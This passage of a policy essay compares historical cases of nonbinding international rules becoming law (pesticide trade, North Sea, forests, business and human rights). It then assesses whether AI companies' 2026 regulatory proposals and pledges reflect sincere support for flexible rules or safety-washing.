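The voluntary stage also exposed problems. In January 1995 the Pesticides Trust, a British group, published case studies of Mexico, Indonesia, the Philippines, Paraguay and Senegal. It found that conditions of pesticide use were largely unchanged in most developing countries, according to Green Left's *Continuing pesticide hazards in developing countries* (1995). Reynolds reported that exporters were still sending pesticides to countries that had officially banned them. A conference paper in BCPC's *Crop Protection in the Developing World Session 4*, written about eight years after the code, put much of the blame on governments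 for doing little to support the code, often because they lacked resources. The paper also praised the industry's own training programmes, so it was hardly neutral, but a procedure that depends on importing countries' decisions needs officials who can make them.

These failures gave campaigners an argument for a treaty, though a treaty could fix only some of them. A binding duty on exporting governments can stop a shipment that the importer has refused, but it can't ensure that farmers wear gloves.

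The convention was also weaker than some people had hoped. After a UNEP and FAO meeting in December 1994, Green Left's *Hope for export bans on dangerous pesticides* predicted that many delegates would push for a ban on exporting products that were illegal at home. Governments instead made the existing procedure binding, and FAO's guide stresses that listing a chemical is not a recommendation to ban it. The voluntary procedure may have kept the stronger rule from being adopted by giving negotiators an easier text to agree on. But exporters would have fought an export ban in any case, and the procedure did not prevent stricter law for long. In 2001 governments adopted the Stockholm Convention, which eliminates or restricts the production and use of certain long-lasting pollutants. Eight of the first twelve chemicals it covered were also on the Rotterdam list.

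Disputes continued after the rules became binding. The parties add chemicals by consensus, and PAN UK's *The Rotterdam Convention* (2023) criticizes a few of them for repeatedly blocking chemicals that the convention's experts have recommended. Some resisted the binding duty to share information about a chemical because voluntary private certification schemes use the list to decide which pesticides to allow, treating a listing as something close to a ban.

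### The North Sea declarations

The countries around the North Sea moved faster. At a conference in London in 1987, their ministers pledged to cut the dangerous substances reaching the sea through rivers by about half between 1985 and 1995. They set the same target for nutrients, which feed algae, in the areas at risk. Because the declaration was nonbinding, ministers could more easily accept a round number before anyone knew exactly how to reach it. In 1988 large algal blooms and the deaths of thousands of seals kept the subject in the news, and ministers added more detailed targets at The Hague in 1990.

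Six of the eight countries belonged to the European Community, which could turn the targets into law. Seven months after the London conference, the Community's Council passed a resolution on protecting the North Sea that invited the Commission to propose rules on urban waste water. The resulting directive of 1991 cites that resolution in its opening lines. A directive on nitrates from farming followed the same year, and in 1992 governments replaced two older treaties on marine pollution in the region with a broader one. The documents link the declaration to the law more directly than in most cases where nonbinding rules became binding, although the Community had been legislating on water since the 1970s and might have acted anyway.

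### Forests: principles in place of a treaty

In July 1990 G7 leaders called for a convention on the world's forests, to be ready for the 1992 Earth Summit. Malaysia and India led the opposition. They regarded forests as a national resource and suspected that rich countries, which had cleared much of their own forest, wanted poorer ones to preserve theirs for everyone's benefit without adequate compensation. The negotiators gave up on a convention before the summit and settled for a set of principles, whose official title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement".

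The principles did not displace a treaty, because the attempt to negotiate one had already failed. It is harder to tell whether they, and the institutions that followed them, made a later treaty less likely. Governments held talks in a UN panel from 1995 to 1997 and then in a UN forum until 2000, producing about 270 proposals for action. In 2000 they created a permanent UN Forum on Forests and told it to consider within five years what a mandate for a legal framework might contain. This led to another nonbinding instrument in 2007. At their next major review, in 2015, governments extended the arrangement to 2030, again without opening treaty negotiations.

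By the late 1990s Malaysia had come to support a forest convention, as did Canada and the EU, but the United States and Brazil opposed one. Every government could take part in the continuing talks while the coalition for a treaty changed, and the talks may have made the lack of a treaty less embarrassing. However, European governments also failed to agree on a binding forest treaty just for Europe, in negotiations that ended in 2013, which suggests that the main obstacle was disagreement about what a treaty should require and who should pay for it.

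Binding rules eventually came from importing countries and owed little to the 1992 principles. The United States prohibited trade in illegally harvested wood in 2008, and the EU adopted a similar regulation in 2010. In 2023 the EU went further and adopted a ban on selling certain goods produced on recently deforested land, though it has since postponed the compliance date. These laws did not need the consent of the countries with the forests because they control access to a market, as LaForge and Orr propose for AI.

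### Business and human rights: national laws without a treaty

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights also followed a failed attempt at stronger rules. In 2003 a group of UN experts approved draft norms that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. Business associations and many governments objected, and in 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing. The secretary-general then appointed the political scientist John Ruggie to work out how to proceed.

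Ruggie advised against negotiating a general treaty straight away. He thought negotiations would take many years and governments might use them as a reason to put off practical measures. This reverses the crowding-out argument, because here the prospect of binding law would delay nonbinding steps. His 31 principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed without a vote in June 2011, restate that governments must protect human rights and say that companies should respect them. Their most influential idea was human rights due diligence. A company looks for harm it may cause or contribute to, including through its suppliers, acts to prevent it, checks whether the action worked, and reports what it did.

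In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them workers who made clothes for foreign brands. French legislators cited the disaster when they argued for a law requiring large companies to plan for such risks, and France adopted the law in 2017. Germany and Norway passed due diligence laws in 2021. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that extended such duties across its member states. Some large companies supported it because they preferred one European rule to a different one in each country.

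Several governments meanwhile used the Guiding Principles to argue against a treaty. In June 2014 Ecuador and South Africa proposed that the Human Rights Council set up a working group to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States and EU members objected that this would distract from putting the principles into practice, or undermine the consensus behind them. The proposal still passed, by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions. But many of the largest multinationals are based in states that voted against it, and a treaty would achieve much less without those states. The working group had not agreed on a text by the end of its eleventh session in October 2025.

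France and Germany both voted no in 2014 but later made due diligence compulsory at home, so their votes alone don't show that they were using soft law to avoid hard law. They may have objected to that forum and that draft mandate, or changed their minds under domestic pressure. The United States also voted no and has no general due diligence law, so its appeal to the principles looks more like a defence of the status quo.

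Rules can also be weakened after they become law. In December 2025, before companies had to comply with the EU directive, negotiators agreed to restrict it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the four cases on five conditions that could plausibly help a nonbinding rule become law.

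| | Chemicals | North Sea | Forests | Business and human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline or review | full participation by 2000 | targets for 1995 | five-year review from 2000 | no deadline for a law |
| Monitoring | circulated import decisions | reports to later conferences | voluntary national reports | mostly companies' own reports |
| Body able to legislate | European Community, for its exporters | European Community | none at the global level | national parliaments and the EU |
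| Industry interest in uniform rules | strong by the early 1990s | limited | divided | strong among some large companies |
| Triggering event | Bhopal | algal blooms and seal deaths | no single event | Rana Plaza |
| Outcome | treaty | EU directives and a treaty | no treaty | national and EU laws, no treaty |

A deadline for reviewing a nonbinding rule is not enough to turn it into law. Governments had such a deadline for forests and roughly met it with another nonbinding text. A disaster isn't enough either, since Bhopal helped produce a voluntary code, and the treaty came fourteen years after the accident.

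The outcomes best fit the explanation that nonbinding rules are more likely to become law where some body has the power to legislate. The North Sea targets and the due diligence principles became binding where a parliament or the EU could act without every government's consent, while the global talks on forests and on business needed much wider agreement. The AI record looks similar so far. The EU's code of practice is backed by a statute and California's SB 53 came from a legislature, whereas the weapons talks depend on consensus. But the Rotterdam Convention shows that governments can also make a rule binding by treaty, if the treaty requires little enough of them.

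The cost of the binding rule, and who would bear it, may matter more than any of the five conditions. The Rotterdam Convention left exporters free to sell to any country that agreed. A strong forest treaty would have stopped some countries from clearing land they wanted to use, while much of the benefit went elsewhere. Shaffer and Pollack expect this kind of conflict over costs to set soft and hard law against each other. Companies, too, are more likely to want a uniform rule when it is cheap to follow or the alternative is worse.

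Four cases cannot show which of these conditions caused nonbinding rules to become law, particularly as several tend to occur together. This section also includes these cases because their outcomes are known and people have written about them. Few people write about codes of conduct that governments adopted and then forgot, so this comparison probably makes it look more common than it is for nonbinding rules to become law. A fairer test would start with every nonbinding international rule adopted in a given decade, record which had a deadline, monitoring or the backing of a legislature, and only then look up which became law.

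## Telling safety-washing from a preference for flexible rules

Someone who wants only the reputation a pledge brings may sign the same declaration and oppose the same bill as someone who sincerely prefers flexible rules. To tell them apart, we have to know what the sincere position commits a person to and compare that with the rest of their conduct.

### The case for flexible rules

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic did not ask for strict rules in 2023 and 2024. The company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

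The dilemma is an equally good argument against waiting, because a legislature that waits for certainty may act too late. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that regulators should start with today's problems and revise their rules regularly, because this builds the skill they will need for more dangerous systems. A legislature can also put a duty in the statute and leave the tests to a body that can update them, as the EU did with its code of practice. Some duties also need little revision. A requirement to disclose safety tests, which Anthropic supported at the time, still works when the tests change.

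Early rules may also lock in the wrong measure. California identifies frontier models by the computing used to train them, which is both too broad and too narrow a measure of risk, according to Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). A model with the same hacking ability as a covered one could escape the law if it was trained with a tenth of the computing, while a harmless model trained inefficiently would fall under it. But Google would still start with California's threshold and have experts replace it with a standard based on capabilities. So on Google's account, the flaw is a reason to let a regulator revise the measure, which is possible only once there is a law. Pledges, by contrast, are too easy to revise, because a company can change its own measure as soon as a model exceeds it, as xAI did.

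The third argument is about competition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to deal with complicated rules. Startups would find it much harder. The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's proposed rules, for example, would apply to a developer of very large models only if it had annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Startups say that revenue thresholds don't spare them, according to Lawfare. They may be partly right, since a large developer can pass on some of its obligations in contracts with its customers. But voluntary standards written by large companies can also burden startups if customers start to demand them.

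Finally, the states that matter most may not join a strict treaty. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow AI development, and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. A treaty that neither country joined would not bind most frontier companies. This is a serious objection to a strict treaty, but not a reason for any government to leave its own developers unregulated. Other countries could also impose conditions on foreign developers that want to sell to their citizens.

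These arguments support laws that regulators can revise, that exempt small developers and that don't depend on a treaty. They aren't arguments against all binding rules, so someone who relies on them should be able to describe a law they would accept.

### How much a signature tells us

Suppose a company that means to keep its promise signs a pledge with probability 0.95, and a company that only wants good press signs with probability 0.90. The numbers are invented, but the gap should be small if the pledge carries no penalty and forbids little. Before the signing, we think the company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is sincere, given that it signed:

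(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 0.51

The signature has moved our estimate from 50% to 51%. The size of this change depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is about 1.06 here. If sincere and insincere companies were equally likely to sign, the ratio would be 1 and the signature would not change our estimate.

With the same numbers, a refusal is more informative. Sincere companies refuse 5% of the time and insincere ones 10%, so a refusal lowers the estimated chance that a company is sincere to 33%. This assumes that companies refuse mainly because they don't want anyone to hold them to the text. A careful company might refuse to promise what it can't deliver, and if careful companies often do this, a refusal is no longer evidence of insincerity.

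Now suppose the company delays a valuable product to fix a safety problem. If a sincere company would do this with probability 0.40 and an insincere one with probability 0.05, the estimated probability that the company is sincere rises from 50% to 89%. The same increase would take 39 signatures if each were independent evidence. It would take more in practice, because a company that signed one pledge for publicity will probably sign the next for the same reason.

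A real delay is harder to interpret. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Six weeks is a long time in this industry, and Amodei said no incident had forced the decision. But small-scale research continued during the delay, and better security benefits Anthropic whatever its motives.

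Anthropic's share price also rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have been reacting to Amodei's statement in the same essay that the company was replacing outside software with its own. Still, if an insincere company would have accepted a similar delay with probability 0.20, the estimate rises only to 67%. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

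### What the companies proposed in 2026

Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios found that all three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, but disagreed about who should have the last word:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the one that regulates aviation, that could block a release from its first day.
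- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model.
- Sam Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries.

The companies' formal proposals differ in similar ways. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposals of five companies, four of which are in the table. The fifth, Microsoft, proposed in 2023 that a regulator license both models and the data centres that train them.

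| Company | Who would examine a new model | Power to block its release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a government agency or approved private evaluators | yes | yes, possibly with randomly assigned evaluators |
| OpenAI | the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | not proposed | yes |
| Google | the developer, which certifies itself to an industry-funded regulator | no discretionary power | yearly, at first only on whether the company followed its own process |
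| Meta | the government, through early access to unfinished models | rejected | not mentioned |

OpenAI published its plan on 3 June as *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified its main weakness. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and if CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. The requirement would therefore be nearly meaningless if CAISI were understaffed.

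On 9 September OpenAI went further in its public demands, urging Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and that any standards the industry set for itself should add to a law, not replace it. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that the request was close to the EU's approach.

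Google's position on audits is unclear. It writes in its paper that companies "could" hire auditors until national benchmarks exist, and that the government might require deeper audits later. In Google's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) calls the audits "voluntary". The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could respond to the findings before the report was final, and the report would go confidentially to the new regulator. These protections would keep security flaws from people who might exploit them, but would also prevent the public from learning whether Google had kept its promises.

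In an essay quoted by Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg objected to any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" because it could put the country's lead at risk. He proposed that AI companies share partly trained models with the government so that it could find and fix security problems early, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. This could give officials more warning than a review just before release, but without giving them the power to act on it.

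Anthropic's demands also grew during the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists in full. Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could stop training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could also hold back models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Amodei wanted companies to remain liable for harm and states to be free to pass stricter laws still.

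### Six tests of a signatory

None of the following questions settles a signatory's motives, but each concerns conduct that a sincere supporter of flexible rules should find easier than someone engaged in safety-washing would:

1. Does it keep its own pledges?
2. Does it take the same position in private as in public?
3. Does it object to how strict a rule is, or to being bound at all?
4. Does it offer a binding alternative to the rules it opposes?
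5. Does it let outsiders monitor it?
6. Does its position change when its stated reasons no longer hold?

In the table, "yes" is the answer that favours sincerity. On the third test, "yes" means the signatory objects only to strictness. For governments, the test is whether they are willing to bind developers. The American column covers the administration in office since January 2025.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | UK government | US government |
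|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keeps pledges | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | pledges too vague | pledges too vague |
| 2. Same in private | mixed | mixed | no evidence | no evidence | no evidence | mixed |
| 3. Objects only to strictness | yes, since 2026 | yes | mostly | no, on releases | unclear | mostly no |
| 4. Binding alternative | yes | yes | partly | none on releases | promised, not introduced | partly |
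| 5. Accepts monitoring | yes, recently | yes, recently | partly | partly | no evidence | no, if international |
| 6. Position follows reasons | partly | mostly | partly | unclear | not so far | partly |

The four companies receive the same mark for keeping their pledges because all of them published the safety framework they promised at Seoul, and the Future of Life Institute's experts found that all of them had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Anthropic's change drew more attention because its original promise was clearer, but that is no reason to mark it lower than a company that promised less.

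Evidence about private positions mostly depends on which documents outsiders have obtained. OpenAI's 2022 white paper to EU officials fits poorly with its public support for licensing a few months later. However, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks on an AI bill in the Senate Commerce Committee, which matches its public requests at the time. Nobody has published comparable documents from Google or Meta, so the lack of evidence against them doesn't show that their private and public positions match.

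Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, is narrower than the company's public statements. Baker Botts reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

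Some of this matches Anthropic's public statements. Amodei had asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, which a judge could provide, and the company had accepted that a sufficiently strict federal law could displace state laws. But his June essay calls for a power to block models with "unacceptable risks", so its readers would probably have expected an agency with more freedom to act. Amodei's November essay, published after the draft became known, asks for broader powers. If the next version of the bill leaves them out, the mismatch with his public position will be harder to excuse.

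The American government's private position also differs from its public one, but in the opposite direction from safety-washing. According to Axios, it publicly promoted deregulation while officials privately conceded that a fully hands-off approach was untenable. The government had already intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

Supporting a binding alternative is weak evidence if it has little chance of passing. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the president's veto and the Senate's 60-vote rule will stop many proposals, so a company can call for a strict federal law without much risk of having to obey it. Support for state bills is better evidence. OpenAI's Lehane endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature, but two of them mainly regulate auditors and other assessors, and a third regulates companies that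 make synthetic DNA. Only the fourth, on chatbots used by children and teenagers, would clearly add duties for products like OpenAI's. OpenAI took a bigger risk when it asked California to require companies to notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into. It did so only after the attack on Hugging Face, but the duty would apply to its own future incidents.

The administration's proposed national standard gets only a "partly" rating because it would also displace state laws. Google's proposed regulator could write and enforce binding rules for its members, but Google hasn't clearly said which duties would be compulsory from the start.

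Anthropic and OpenAI currently offer more monitoring than the others. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised to match it. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. They can examine training as well as finished models, and their job includes checking whether the company keeps its commitments. Google and Meta have agreed to external auditors under the White House accord, but so have Anthropic and OpenAI. Google signed the EU's code of practice, but Meta refused to.

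Anthropic's change of position in 2026 is fairly consistent with the reasons it had given earlier. It had said that strict rules were premature because the risks were unclear. Once Amodei thought models such as Mythos had made the cyber risk undeniable, he asked for mandatory testing. This supports his explanation for the company's earlier caution, though Anthropic itself decided when the evidence was good enough.

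OpenAI's explanation is less convincing. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer. A year later, Lehane said the recent jump in capabilities was why OpenAI supported some state bills it had not previously endorsed. But OpenAI's objection was about which government should regulate the models, and making them more capable does not resolve it. Lehane's other reason, that states should act until Congress does, fits the change better.

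Meta is hard to judge on this test. It opposed California's bill in 2024 because nobody had agreed on standards for safety tests, and Google's paper still describes such standards as unfinished, so Meta's reason may still hold. But Zuckerberg now gives a different reason, competition with other countries. In Britain, ministers first said they needed to understand the risks before legislating, and later said they had to finish a consultation on copyright. The AI Security Institute has since given them a much better understanding of the risks, but they have not introduced a frontier AI bill.

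### When people in one organisation disagree

The Bayes example treats a company as one person, but people within a company can disagree about regulation. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause now but wanted the option of one. Some signatories worked for companies that had not yet asked for anything similar. Likewise, OpenAI's request for binding rules and its president's donation in support of candidates who oppose them could both be sincere.

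A company may contradict itself simply because different people write its safety framework and do its lobbying, so a single statement is weak evidence of what the company as a whole will do. An executive's essay is stronger evidence if the company's lobbyists then support a bill that contains the same ideas.

Disagreement within a company does not fully excuse it, however, because its leaders decide which department prevails when safety and sales conflict, and they may benefit from letting both carry on. Sincere safety researchers can give a pledge credibility that a public relations department could not, even if the company's lobbyists are opposing a law that would enforce it. In that case, the company would be safety-washing despite the researchers' sincerity.

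### Support for regulation can also be self-interested

Regulatory capture occurs when companies influence the rules or regulators meant to restrain them to serve their own interests. An established AI company might support expensive safety duties because it can afford them and its rivals can't. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to build a "moat" against rivals in this way, according to the newsletter AI Central.

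AI Central makes a similar charge about the White House accord. It argues that if Congress later writes the accord's measures into law, the six signatories will have drafted the rules themselves and complied before anyone else had to. This plausibly explains how a pledge could serve large companies even if it becomes law, but it explains less well why Anthropic had also asked for a legal power to block its own models.

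Critics also worry about which harms the companies want regulated. Google's plan would create a special regime for frontier models and leave most everyday uses of AI to existing law, with some amendments. Tech Policy Press describes this as an attempt to decide what counts as an AI problem. Everyday products are a large part of Google's business, so this division suits the company, but there are good reasons to treat a chatbot's mistakes differently from help with building a biological weapon.

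Self-interest is just as common among companies that oppose regulation. Platformer observed that Zuckerberg's policy proposals closely matched Meta's commercial interests, including fewer restrictions on training data while Meta was fighting lawsuits over such data. If a commercial motive discredits Anthropic's support for a law, it also discredits Meta's opposition to one. If critics call a company's opposition to a bill safety-washing and its support for the same bill capture, neither accusation is evidence about the company, because they would accuse it whichever side it took.

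The content of a company's proposal is more informative about its motives. A company trying to keep out small rivals should want a low threshold for regulation, so that the rules cover those rivals, and little liability for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead proposed rules for only the largest developers, and Anthropic wants companies to remain liable even if they follow the rules. These proposals don't fit well with a plan to exclude startups, though high thresholds could still burden a mid-sized competitor that was about to cross them. A legal limit on the speed of development could also help the leading companies by sparing them an expensive race.

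The proposed waiting period is a useful case because it would probably hurt the leading company most. Competitors could catch up while the leader was unable to use its best model to build the next one. For now, Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. A company that feared falling behind by acting alone would choose a shorter wait, but so would one that wanted credit for the idea without accepting the full delay. If a bill with the longer period reaches a vote, Anthropic's lobbying on that clause will be better evidence of its motives than the essay that proposed it.
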